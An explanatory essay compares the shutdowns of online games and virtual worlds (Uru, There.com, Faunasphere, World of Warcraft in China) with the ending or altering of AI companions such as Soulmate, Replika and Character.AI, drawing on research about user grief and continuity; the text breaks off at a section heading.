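# What shutdowns of online games and virtual worlds teach about retiring AI companions

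## How online worlds and AI companions are run, and how they end

A virtual world is an online place, often a game, that many people share through characters they control and that persists when they log off. An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that runs on an AI model and that a person talks to over time as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies run both as services, mostly on their own computers, so they can shut down either one. Faunasphere, a browser game about raising animals and cleaning up a polluted world, closed on 15 March 2011, and its players saw a network error. Its publisher, Big Fish Games, had given them a month's notice, as *What Happens at the End of the World?* (Consalvo and Begy, 2012) reports. In September 2023, users of Soulmate, a companion app with a few thousand active users, got one week's notice after the company that owned it changed hands, according to Al-Sibai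 in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*.

When an operator permanently ends an online service, the games industry calls it a "sunset". Not every online game can be closed this way. PC Gamer (2018) pointed out that players could still find busy servers for Battlefield 1942, Unreal Tournament and Counter-Strike 1.6, older shooters whose servers players could run themselves. Later games that run only on the publisher's machines last as long as the publisher keeps paying for them. Whether a service can outlive its operator depends on who holds the parts needed to run it.

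### The parts of a virtual world

A player's computer runs a program called the client, which draws the world on the screen and sends the player's moves over the internet to the server, a program on the operator's machines. The server takes in every player's moves, works out the results under the rules of the game, and sends each client an update. The two programs are built separately. For example, the makers of Battlestar Galactica Online, a space-combat game that closed in 2019, built the client with Unity, a commercial game engine, so that it ran in the player's browser, and wrote the server in a different language, Erlang.

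The server uses a database to record each character's name, possessions and progress and the state of whatever players have built, so the world is still there when a player comes back the next day. In Club Penguin, Disney's online world for children, the database recorded the furniture in every igloo. The client displays such things but does not keep the authoritative copy, because players could edit a record kept on their own machines.

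Licences can also stop a studio from handing a closed game over to its players. When Bossa Studios announced in 2019 that it would close Worlds Adrift, players asked why it could not publish the code so they could keep playing. According to Welch-Murphy (2019), *Bossa Studios To Close Worlds Adrift*, the studio answered that the game contained third-party tools, plugins and licensed code that it had no right to share, that the game would not run without them, and that removing them would be a huge undertaking. A studio that wants to move on has its own reasons to give that answer, but the obstacle is common. Licences can cover a game's setting as well as its code. Warhammer Online was set in a fictional universe owned by another company, and PC Gamer lists it among the games that closed when the publisher, Electronic Arts, let the licence expire.

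When an online game closes, it also loses its players. In 2023 the Digital Preservation Coalition, which keeps a public list of digital material at risk, moved closed games from "Critically Endangered" to "Practically Extinct". The coalition's *Shut Down or Discontinued Video Games* (2023) explains that the servers, the games themselves and their users have already been lost. Hobbyists may rebuild a server, but its former players have gone elsewhere.

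After closure, the player is left with a client that has nothing to connect to. Even the single-player part of a game can stop working. Darkspore's stopped when the publisher's servers shut down, because its copy protection required a connection to them. The Coalition notes that bypassing the protection is illegal.

### The parts of an AI companion

When a user types a message to a companion, the app sends it to the operator's servers. Software there combines a description of who the companion is, some notes about the user, the recent conversation and the new message into one text for the AI model. The model computes a reply from that text using its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Safety filters may check the message, the reply or both. The app then displays the result, and the process repeats with each new message.

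The description, or persona, is the written account, name, voice and settings that give the companion its character. It can be short. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of how companions behave in risky conversations, gave the model that played the character only a character card, the dialogue so far and a cue to respond, so the rest of the character's manner had to come from the model.

A companion's memory is the stored chats and notes about the user that it draws on later. The model keeps nothing between conversations, so the operator's software chooses which of these to give it. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts past dialogue into session summaries, records of particular episodes and a running profile of the user. In tests on four underlying models, replies that drew on this sorted memory scored 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence than replies from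 models given the complete raw chat history, with another AI model as the judge. The team works for the company that makes the system, though a competing product, Mem0, did about as well in the same test. Memory can be separated from the model, since one memory system worked with all four. A full transcript is also a poorer basis for a companion than the memory an operator builds from it, so a user who saves every chat before a closure still lacks that memory.

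The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) ("When an AI companion company dies"), makes a related point without the measurements. It describes a character as the joint product of a persona that defines who it is, a model that shapes its phrasing, a memory system that selects what to bring back from old conversations, and a safety policy that limits what it may say. An update can alter any of these without the user knowing. A chat log shows what the character said but cannot preserve how it would answer next.

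The operator controls almost all of this. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists models, memory systems, accounts, interfaces and content policies as things the platform controls. But a small companion company may rent its model from a larger one and so depend on that company's terms. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 occasions on which platforms altered or ended companions. One of them is the case of Janitor AI, which lost its connection to an outside model because of the supplier's terms.

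This arrangement is not technically necessary. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) describes a companion whose persona and long-term memory stay on equipment in the user's home, and which can start conversations or give reminders without being messaged first. But running a companion at home takes hardware and skill, and Yuan and colleagues found that users in China did not have equal access to either.

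The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a large platform on which people talk to AI characters, has produced a rough list of a companion service's assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid over $32 million for the brand, the website and apps, the AI models and certain other assets. Disney bid $20 million for a package that includes a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. User information goes with the platform so that existing users can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories, but accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026.

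Users have no vote on any of this, though others have objected on their behalf. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's data privacy. By their count, the platform holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI responds that the buyer wants to run the platform and is not a data buyer. Both sides assume that the company holds the chats.

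Side by side, the parts of the two kinds of service match up roughly like this:

| What the part does | Virtual world | AI companion | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the service to the user | Client program | App or website | The user has a copy, which usually needs the operator's servers |
| Works out what happens next | Server software | Model weights | The operator or its supplier |
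| Keeps the record | Database of characters, items and places | Memory | The operator |
| Gives the service its character | Art, story and setting | Persona | The operator, though users often write personas themselves |
| Sets limits | Game rules and moderation | Safety filters | The operator |
| Carries other people's rights | Licences for code and settings | Rights in copyrighted characters, terms of the model supplier | Outside companies |
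| Responds to the user | Other players, and the game itself | Model, persona and memory working together | Players outlast the server; the companion stays with the operator |

Online worlds and AI companions match closely except in the last row. When a world closes, its players still exist and can find one another elsewhere, as the Faunasphere players did in forums they had set up beforehand. A companion, though, is made of the parts that the operator switches off. Yuan and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that the central loss is often a particular other when a companion closes and a shared service or environment when a game does.

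### Why services close

The most obvious reason for a shutdown is money. Mark Jacobs, who ran the studio Mythic Entertainment and shut several online games, told PC Gamer that a developer sometimes has to decide whether it can afford to keep a game that is losing money or distracting the studio from its main work. AI companions have the added expense of computing power for every reply. 爱范儿, citing Reuters, reported that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Despite this large audience, the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would wind down if no workable bid came in.

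Law or safety is the second common reason, and it affects companions far more than games and virtual worlds. In April 2026 five Chinese state agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI services that simulate a human personality in sustained emotional interaction. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. Several large companies then withdrew the characters their users had made. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the withdrawals as compliance with the new restrictions. Yuan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that other companion services kept running with adjustments and that the rules did not prescribe one way of withdrawing. They do not treat the rules as proof of why any particular company acted. The rules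 clearly prompted the withdrawals, but it is harder to say how much of the outcome was the companies' own choice.

An operator may also close a service to replace it with a newer one. Disney shut Club Penguin in early 2017 while building Club Penguin Island, a 3D successor for mobile devices, and encouraged players to switch. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend, from ChatGPT.

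Do and colleagues sorted their 30 companion cases by the reason the company or the press gave, counting one case under two headings. Safety, regulation or third-party rules accounted for 15, commercial or organisational trouble for 11, and ordinary product development for 5. Among the 11 cases in which a companion disappeared outright, commercial reasons were the most common, with six, followed by safety or regulation with five and product development with one. Companies choose which reasons to state, and the reasons also overlap. Character.AI, for example, blamed its bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Even so, the reasons affect how a service ends. A studio retiring an unprofitable game can usually pick the date. A company facing a legal deadline has less choice, and one that has run out of cash may have no staff left to manage the ending.

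### Closing a service and changing it

Only 8 of the 30 cases were closures of a whole service. In three more, a particular companion, persona or model was removed while the platform stayed up, as when Character.AI took down characters that infringed other companies' copyright. Do and colleagues count all 11 as withdrawals, because the user can no longer reach whoever they were talking to. An earlier version of their scheme classified cases only by whether the service was still running, so it had no category for the loss of one character on a working platform. Users described that loss in much the same terms as a full shutdown.

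The other 19 cases left the companion in place and altered it:

- Four changed the underlying model. After Character.AI brought in a model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters had become repetitive and unlike themselves.
- One removed a feature. Replika, a companion app, dropped erotic role-play in February 2023.
- Seven cut the amount of contact or how long it lasted. The app Chai, in an experiment, limited visible chat history to the latest 14 days.
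- Five narrowed what people could talk about, for instance by sending emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model.
- Two closed one route to the companion, such as an iPhone app, and left another open.

These numbers do not measure how often changes hurt users, because Do and colleagues included a change in the catalogue only if there was a documented bad reaction to it. Updates that nobody minded are therefore missing, while complete shutdowns were included without such evidence. The list does show that a service can keep running and still take away what its users came for. The paper distinguishes technical continuity, meaning that the service remains accessible, from relational continuity, meaning that the user can go on with an established companion in the ways that sustained the relationship. Replika kept technical continuity in 2023, but many of its users thought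 it had broken relational continuity, and some concluded that their companion was no longer the same one.

A participant interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said that any system update, even a minor glitch, could be "a devastating blow to the bond between us." In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) treat updates that change a companion's identity as a subtler form of the vulnerability to closure. Their paper proposes hypotheses but does not test them.

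A change can be harder to get over than an ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that users think of the companion as separate from the infrastructure that runs it. Those who blamed the platform for a change and thought it reversible got stuck in long cycles of trying to repair the companion. Endings that users chose themselves and that were clearly final made emotional closure easier.

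Games change while people are playing them, too. World of Warcraft was still running in 2018, but some players preferred a server that other players ran without the publisher, so they could play the game as it was in 2004. Unlike a patch to a game, which alters the place where people meet, a patch to an AI companion can alter the companion itself.

Game operators have had decades to work out how much warning to give before ending a service, what to refund, how to mark the last night, what players may keep, and when to let them run the servers. Some of these practices may depend on features that AI companions share, such as an operator who sets the date, paying subscribers, and a stored record of what users did. Others may depend on a crowd of players who know one another, or on software that can run without its maker, which companions may lack.

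## What players lose when an online world closes

The number of accounts that a closure ends is a poor guide to what an online world meant to the people who used it. Most of the evidence on what it meant to them comes from researchers who played alongside users, interviewed them or read what they wrote to one another. They have studied at least five closures this way: Uru: Ages Beyond Myst in 2004, There.com in 2010, Faunasphere in 2011, the Chinese servers of World of Warcraft in January 2023, and the shooter Battlefield: Bad Company 2 in late 2023.

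### Five closures and how researchers studied them

Uru, the online successor to the best-selling single-player puzzle game Myst, had an estimated 10,000 players when its servers shut down on 9 February 2004. In *Communities of Play*, Pearce (2008) describes her eighteen-month ethnography of a group of Uru players she calls The Gathering. She played with them as a full member, took screenshots, interviewed them inside the games and read their forums and email lists. The group had about 350 members, aged from about 14 to 72. Most were in their forties and fifties and half were women, whereas the typical player of an online fantasy game at the time was a man of about 25. As the anthropologist Jessica Falcone notes in *Virtual Ruination*, Pearce did not experience the 2004 shutdown herself, so her account of that night relies on what players told her later.

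There.com was a 3D social world where people drove buggies, played cards and designed clothes and houses for one another. When it closed on 9 March 2010, its users scattered across the internet. For *What Happens when a Cyberworld Ends?* (2013), Márquez observed and interviewed former users in other virtual worlds and on Facebook, YouTube and forums, and collected their chat logs, blogs and videos. The paper gives no number of participants. It aims to convey what it was like to be a displaced user rather than describe all of them.

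Consalvo and Begy surveyed players of Faunasphere, the game about raising animals, in March 2010, a year before it closed. They reached players through the game's forum and newsletter, and *Achievements, Motivations and Rewards in Faunasphere* reports 671 completed forms. Of those who answered, 93% were women, 71% were over 35, and 61% had never played another game of the kind. The survey was too early to cover the closure, but it established what players had enjoyed about the game.

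World of Warcraft is a fantasy game by the American company Blizzard, which relied on a local partner, NetEase, to run it in China. The two companies failed to renew their agreement, and Soo (2022) reported in November that Blizzard would suspend most of its games there. The servers shut down two months later, after 18 years. Xu and de Wildt (2024), in *Grieving World of Warcraft's Chinese Server Shutdown*, report that more than 3.2 million people in China played over those years. The researchers joined players who had moved to Taiwanese servers and used WeChat groups, the large player forum NGA and the video site Bilibili to observe those left behind. They also did some interviews but do not say how many.

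Bad Company 2, by contrast, was a shooter played in short matches with no lasting world between them. Its online servers closed on 8 December 2023, more than thirteen years after its release, according to MobyGames' *Battlefield* page. Brechtelsbauer, Schwehn and Laumer (2025), in *How Does a Video Game Shutdown Impact Players?*, analysed posts and comments on the game's Reddit forum and interviewed 21 of its members. They grouped the effects on players under six themes and examined what the forum did for its members during the shutdown.

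### What they mourned

Xu and de Wildt distinguish five things players lose: the world, their virtual body, their hard work, their friends, and an intimate part of their own lives. The studies of Uru and There.com did not use this list, but they describe most of the same losses.

| What players mourned | Who recorded it | How players expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| The place | Pearce, Márquez, Xu and de Wildt | They called the world home and themselves refugees or homeless |
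| Their own character | Pearce, Márquez, Xu and de Wildt | They spoke of a death, or of losing a part of themselves |
| Their work | Márquez, Xu and de Wildt | They missed houses, objects and years of progress |
| Company | Pearce, Márquez, Xu and de Wildt | They feared losing friends and set up groups to find them again |
| A period of their life | Márquez, Xu and de Wildt | They said goodbye to their youth, or to years they had spent in the world |

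Members of The Gathering expected to miss the group, and were surprised to find that they were grieving for their avatars, the figures that represented them in the game. The older Myst games showed the world through the player's eyes, with no body in view. Uru gave players a body they could design, and for the first time they could see themselves inside a place they had loved for years. Some of the group's leaders were disabled, and in Uru they could run and jump.

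In a magazine essay for *In-Depth*, written when There.com closed, Pearce (2010) describes people she had met there: a woman who used the world's voice chat to recover her speech after a car accident, a young man who overcame a severe fear of people, and two women in their fifties, both confined to their homes by allergies, who became leading designers and best friends. She writes that avatars, unlike the people behind them, do not survive a closure. For these users, the avatar was partly a way to do things they otherwise could not, so losing it was more like losing equipment they depended on than losing a toy.

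The most tangible loss is work. There.com's users made clothes, vehicles and buildings and sold them to one another, and some earned real income. They also founded a university inside the world, where they taught one another image editing and 3D modelling. One woman was promoted from receptionist to graphic artist after her employer learned that she knew Photoshop, which she had picked up in There. When the world closed, she kept the skill, but no one could use the objects she and others had designed, and the sales stopped.

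When an online world closes, players lose the company of people they know only by sight, as well as friends. On the last night of the Chinese Warcraft servers, players gathered at the gate of their capital city and typed farewells as the system counted down the seconds. Kierst (2023) quotes one of them: "Goodbye to all you familiar strangers!" Friends can exchange phone numbers before a server stops, but people who only recognize each other from standing in the same square every evening seldom do.

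Kierst also recorded the farewell "Goodbye, my youth!" Many of these players had started as students or teenagers and had grown up playing their characters. Brechtelsbauer and colleagues relate their findings on Bad Company 2 to research on nostalgia, so players can apparently associate a game with a period of their lives even if it has no virtual world to live in.

A psychologist writing in The Conversation describes a 2018 survey that asked 740 adults from various countries about their attachment to physical and digital places. The questions covered how special a place was, what it contributed to the person's identity, the people they associated with it, and their affection for it. On average, respondents reported more affection for digital places than for their physical homes. This shows that people can have a great deal to lose, but the survey did not follow anyone through a closure.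 The psychologist also writes that Chinese players would "doubtless" pass through five stages of grief, but this is a prediction rather than a result.

Members of The Gathering reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress after the shutdown, though Pearce does not present these self-reports as a diagnosis. Uru ran for less than a year, and most players arrived in its last three months. Most of The Gathering joined only in the last month or so, so length of membership may be a poor guide to how hard members will find a closure.

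### Where the players went

The Gathering had set up a web forum shortly before Uru's servers stopped, and its members used it to decide where to go. They ruled out one science-fiction game because it was too violent. After much debate they agreed that members could settle in different places, and over time the group spread over five worlds, two of which members had built. But about 300 of the 350 chose There, partly because of its avatars, which were cartoonish but could express much more than those in Second Life, its better-known competitor. Second Life's avatars looked more realistic but moved stiffly. "Here, our avatars breathe," said Leesa, the group's reluctant leader, of There.

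When hundreds of users arrived in There at once, the world slowed down for their neighbours. Some residents feared that so many newcomers would take over, and others harassed them. The group had to move five times before There's managers found it an island of its own, which they did by pressing the existing occupants to leave. The hostility brought the group closer together. By September 2005, members of The Gathering made up nearly half of those who attended There's real-life meeting, and the group's leaders sat on the elected board that advised the company.

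After Uru closed, players rebuilt parts of it in other virtual worlds. The social centre of an Uru neighbourhood was a fountain, and players reconstructed it in There, in Second Life and in a world they made with Adobe's Atmosphere software. A player whom Pearce calls Damanji designed cone-shaped houses in the style of Uru, and the University of There came to consist largely of them. Another group of about 200 Uru players had moved to Second Life, where some of them began building a near-exact replica of parts of the game. Players there later created Numbakulla, a new game inspired by Uru. Uru's story was also about restoring a lost civilisation, so the players were continuing much the same task.

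They also brought their characters, in a sense, although no file moved from Uru to There. Each member made a new avatar with There's tools and remained the person the others knew. Pearce concludes that the group produces an avatar's identity together. When others respond to something a player does, the player does more of it and develops a personality that they might not have shown anywhere else. Such an identity can survive the change to a new avatar if enough of the group is there to recognise it.

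There.com's own users had less success when it closed in 2010. For members of The Gathering who were still in There, it was the second world they had lost. There.com had 14 main islands and dozens of smaller ones, which users explored by buggy and hoverboard. Other companies tried to recruit them. Twinity offered to exchange some of There's currency for its own, Activeworlds offered six months free and a world for former There users to run, and Second Life prepared a welcome area. The users tried nearly everything and reported back to one another on Facebook, where many had opened accounts under names such as "Mike There". Some places had no vehicles, and others were closer to chat rooms than worlds. In Twinity's lounge for There users, one visitor said, people mostly talked about how bad all the other worlds were. Most eventually settled in Second Life, the largest and the most like There,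 though one user with avatars all over the internet told Márquez of being "not happy in any world".

When Warcraft closed in mainland China, its players could still play the same game in the same language on Taiwanese servers. For *Playing Across the Strait*, Xu (2026) played among them on one such server from February to April 2023 and followed their conversations on forums, video sites and WeChat. Many arrived alone because their guilds, the teams they had played with for years, had broken up. They looked for new teammates on social media or paid strangers to take them through the harder fights, and they complained that everything now cost money. They also ran into differences in writing and abbreviations, and into political hostility that earlier waves of mainland players had stirred up. Newcomers tried at first to be polite and fit in, but as their numbers grew, some began to resist the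 local ways of doing things, and the two sides stayed apart.

After the same kind of closure, Uru's group formed a close-knit colony while Warcraft's Chinese players scattered as individuals. One plausible explanation is that Uru's group was small, had a leader and a forum, and had to decide together because its game no longer existed anywhere, whereas a Warcraft player could log in to the Taiwanese servers without consulting anyone. Advance warning does not explain the difference, since the Chinese players had about two months' notice. Two cases are too few to settle the question.

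### When a world comes back

Three of these worlds later reopened, including Uru, which returned in 2007 as Myst Online: Uru Live. According to her project page, *Communities of Play*, Pearce helped Turner Broadcasting bring the scattered players together to make the business case. The new version closed on 10 April 2008, and players had to leave again. Falcone, drawing on Pearce's book, recounts that they were better prepared this time but still mourned. Many stayed to the end in what some called a wake. Europeans who could not be online at that hour left their avatars in their neighbourhoods, where friends watched over them.

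There.com reopened in May 2012, two years after it closed. Some former users came back, but many who had settled elsewhere, especially in Second Life, did not. The reopened world lacked many of the people who had made the old one worth visiting.

Blizzard never called the closure of Warcraft in China final, and the game later returned. The Star's *Chinese gamers bid sad farewell to 'World of Warcraft'* (2023) quotes Blizzard China, which described the closure as a "temporary unhappy suspension" and let players save their data. Xu found that players on the Taiwanese servers, hoping for a return, hesitated to put time, money or feeling into a place they regarded as temporary, and she describes their condition as a suspended life. The study of companion communities in the previous section found a similar condition among users who believed that a change to their AI companion was reversible.

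Blizzard and NetEase renewed their partnership in April 2024. RADII's *China Gamers Amass Digital Army Ahead of World of Warcraft Classic Expansion* describes a rush of interest within days of the announcement and calls it "cultural reclamation". The loss of the game world, and of characters whose records had survived, proved temporary. But restoring the servers could not by itself reunite guilds whose members had drifted apart, or give players back their youth. It is unclear whether the guilds re-formed, because Xu finished her fieldwork a year before the deal.

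The return also complicates the conclusion of *Grieving World of Warcraft's Chinese Server Shutdown*. In the journal version, published in November 2024, Xu and de Wildt argue that online attachments differ from offline ones because an operator can erase the world, its inhabitants and everything in it at once. They are right that the company has that power, but in this case it could also restore the world. Players had lost access, which they could not regain themselves, and they could not know how long the loss would last because both the shutdown and the return depended on a contract.

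### The players nobody followed

All of these studies are skewed toward the players who cared most about the game, because they recruited people who were still gathering after it closed.

Pearce followed a group of about 350 Uru players, and about 200 more formed the other group in Second Life. Together they made up roughly 5% of Uru's estimated 10,000 players. Pearce says the total number who moved to other worlds is unknown. The other players may have joined smaller groups, gone back to playing alone, or simply bought another game. There.com attracted more than 1.5 million people over its lifetime, and Márquez's informants were those who kept talking about it.

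Xu's study selected players for their attachment, counting them as members of a diaspora only if they had shown long devotion to the Chinese servers and regarded them as their homeland. That is a reasonable way to study what exile feels like, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the 3.2 million felt exiled. Brechtelsbauer and colleagues interviewed 21 members of a forum for a thirteen-year-old shooter. Even the Faunasphere survey, the largest of the samples, reached players through the forum and the newsletter, so it missed anyone who ignored both.

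Records occasionally include milder reactions. One Warcraft player told reporters he was glad to have more time for his wife. A There.com user told Márquez that this was the third virtual world to close on them, and that they would not move to a fourth. They took the closure as a sign to build up their life offline. That user grieved and said so, but a count of migrants would have missed their loss.

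Players outside the studies were not necessarily fine. The studies would have missed a person who had no friends in the game, knew of no forum and lost the one place where they felt at ease, just as they would have missed a person who did not care. The homebound designers whom Pearce met in There had each other, but someone in their position without a friend to follow would not have turned up in Second Life to be interviewed.

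The other gap is in long-term follow-up. Xu watched for three months and Pearce for eighteen, and Márquez left the effects of There.com's reopening to a later paper. Pearce kept in touch with Uru's players for years, which is why their second closure is on record, but she was following those who had stayed together. None of this work measures the same people before a closure and again a year or two afterwards. An operator could make that possible, because it has a list of everyone who ever logged in. Big Fish Games gave Begy and Consalvo usage data and circulated their survey while Faunasphere was open. If it had also sent a survey to a random sample of accounts a year after the closure, researchers could now estimate how many players minded.

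### One another, or the animals?

Much of the research on games supports Yuan and colleagues' view that when a game closes, players lose a shared environment more than a particular individual. Pearce tells the companies she advises that friendship is the most important thing in a virtual world, and that players "come for the game, but stay for the people". On this view, players grieve mostly for one another and for the place where they met, so their losses would be a poor model for losing an AI companion.

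Further support comes from the closure of the BioWare Social Network, a set of forums for fans of story-driven games. In *Exploring the forced closure of a brand community*, researchers analysed the thread announcing the closure, which drew 8,891 posts. Members were mainly upset about losing their relationships with one another and access to the creative work they had shared. But the games themselves carried on, so members had little else to lose, and this result was almost inevitable.

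The Gathering is a better test of whether players lose more than company, because the group kept most of its people. About 300 of them moved to There together, yet they still mourned their old avatars and took the trouble to rebuild a fountain. If company had been all that mattered, the forum would have been enough. Pearce's account of how avatars develop suggests that losing one is partly a social loss too, since the group helps to make it. Even so, having new avatars among old friends did not end the grief for the old ones.

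People can also miss a virtual place when they haven't lost touch with anyone from it. Falcone spent years studying Buddhist communities in Second Life, where users build and pay for their own temples, and temples vanish when the rent becomes too much. When the Bodhi Sim, a site with virtual pilgrimage routes, closed for lack of donations, people grieved for it even though Second Life kept running and they kept their avatars and contacts. One man told her that he had first found Buddhism there, or at least that it had spurred his interest. Falcone herself was sad to find that a small chapel had gone, even though she could still write to its builder, who explained why he had removed it.

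Faunasphere is the hardest case for the claim. The game had no guilds or teams, and a player could do nearly everything alone. Its rewards all went toward breeding and caring for animals. Cleaning up pollution earned experience for the animal that did it, and an animal that gained a level laid an egg. If a different animal sat on the egg, the offspring combined features of both and was unlike either. Players called themselves caretakers, the role the game gave them, and spent what they earned on food, nests and decorations for the creatures' home. After a year or two, a player might own animals that existed nowhere else.

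Consalvo and Begy's later book, *Players and Their Pets*, follows the game from its test phase to its closure. Players hardly needed one another in the game, but its closure still left some of them heartbroken. One chapter is titled "Why Am I So Heartbroken?", according to DiGRA, the association of games researchers.

Players may have been grieving for their friendships as well as for the animals. They could chat, visit each other's gardens and keep lists of friends, and when the game closed they used an existing Facebook group and forums to share memories and decide what to do next. Nobody has separated the two kinds of grief by, for example, comparing players who had friends in the game with players who had none. Begy and Consalvo's survey might have made this possible if a second survey had followed the closure.

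The research may also overstate the importance of the social side. Researchers found their informants in groups that had stayed together, and people who work to keep a group together are likely to say that the group is what matters. Someone who had raised animals for two years without speaking to anybody would have left no posts to analyse. The safest reading is that the players in these studies fought hardest to keep one another's company, and were best able to keep it. Faunasphere's caretakers could regroup on Facebook, but their animals were on Big Fish Games' servers and were lost when the servers shut down.

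## Estimating what users will lose when an AI companion ends

An operator that plans to close an AI companion has to guess how many users the closure will hurt, and how badly. Research on game closures is of little help because it mostly followed the keenest players. Studies of AI companions are few and recent, but more relevant. Researchers have questioned users while a service was shutting down, counted what users wrote after a companion changed, and compared 30 such events.

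### Soulmate's users

When Soulmate's users learned in September 2023 that the app would close in a week, Jaime Banks, who studies relations between people and machines at Syracuse University, got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. According to Scientific American, she posted a request on an online forum and dozens of users replied. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown, covering the loss, what they had decided to do and how they were coping.

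Most users described the loss as a death, some figuratively and some literally. They did not mistake the companion for a person, and many told the researcher something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Some said they had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, and some described themselves as introverted or autistic.

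Users often worked with the companion they were about to lose to decide what to do. Most then saved its persona so they could recreate it on another platform. Many of these users did not see the shutdown as the companion's end, though an operator may.

The 58 volunteered through a forum, so this study has the same bias as the studies of displaced players. It shows the range of what an ending can mean to users, but not how common each reaction was among Soulmate's users. Other research supports the point that people can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) surveyed 204 users of ChatGPT and Replika, interviewed 30, and found some who were deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. An operator therefore can't assume that users who know they are talking to software won't mind when it ends.

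### What makes one ending worse than another

Users of the same service can react very differently to the same change. To find out why, Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected posts for *"Death" of a Chatbot* from five Reddit communities devoted to chatbots and AI relationships. They had 307,717 posts after removing deleted and empty ones. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 and found that 50 (10%) dealt with an ending, defined broadly as anything that substantially disrupted an existing connection. This could be an update, a lost phone, or the user's own decision to uninstall the app.

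The 10% is a rough figure. When the researchers ran an AI classifier over the whole collection to find more such posts, it flagged 28% of the collection, about twice its rate in the sample. They then read about 800 posts closely, stopping when further reading added nothing new. They concluded that reactions depend less on what technically happened than on how users interpret it, which is shaped by whom users blame, whether the loss seems final, how human the companion seems, and who ended the relationship.

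Users who blame the company tend to picture the companion as intact but held captive. One wrote of a companion "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and users with this view asked one another for ways around the restrictions. Users who believe the companion itself has changed seldom try to rescue it, because they think it is gone, and instead look back on the relationship.

When a loss seems reversible, trying to repair the companion can itself cause distress. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations, letters and memories into the system, knowing each time that "she will glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and could not stop. Psychologists use the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss without a clear end, in which the person or thing seems neither present nor gone. A companion that still replies but no longer seems like itself fits that description. Users who took the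 loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. Users' wording doesn't reliably show whether they took the loss as final, since some who wrote of a companion's death also wrote of having partly "reincarnated" it on another service.

How users refer to a companion is a better guide to what they will lose. Those who named it, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative also wrote about heartbreak and grief, while those who wrote about a tool mostly complained about poor service. *After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) offers similar evidence from the Chinese social network Weibo. It followed 114 accounts through the closure of user-made characters on the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Accounts that posted more about companionship, shared history or farewell after the announcement later posted more about saving records and rebuilding personas. The study covered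 only the most active accounts, and it measured what people wrote in public, not what they felt.

Users who ended the relationship themselves knew why it had ended, and they coped better, even when the decision hurt. One set rules, such as not returning to the chat or looking for a replacement character, and kept to them with support from other people. Another left a companion that had helped them realise they were transgender, because they wanted to live as a transgender person offline.

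An operator can't know in advance whom its users will blame, but it does know whether the closure is final and can tell them. It also can't learn from this study how many users will react in each way, because the researchers read a snapshot of public posts, most of them in English, and did not follow anyone over time.

### Mourning a companion that still replies

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. In response, the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted back began to answer "let's change the subject".

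De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative ones afterwards. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. They found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor the usual complaints about updates explain it.

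The share of posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose fivefold, from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721, but was still less than one in 150. Refunds came up much more often, rising from 3 posts to 321.

Software had sorted the posts by emotion, so two of the researchers checked 100 that it had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. In 40, the user felt that they had lost their Replika altogether, although the app was still running. So some users mourned a companion they could still talk to, but counting the posts labelled as sad would overstate how many.

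The researchers also ran experiments, since they could not rule out other causes from posts alone. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 when the companion stayed the same and 51 when it turned cold and rejected them. The latter fell to 39 if the company let users return to the old version. Replika had made a similar offer in March 2023 to users who had joined before February. That may have helped, but in the experiment the offer only partly reduced the loss.

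Users can mourn a companion even when an update improves it. In another experiment, with 302 users, the average mourning score was 14 when the companion did not change, 21 when it understood language better, and 40 when it could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Participants agreed that both updates made the app more capable. The updates were imagined, so the scores are better evidence of what makes a change hurt than of how much a real one will. But they suggest that engineers who judge an update by its technical quality can miss how it affects the relationship.

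### Comparing thirty disruptions

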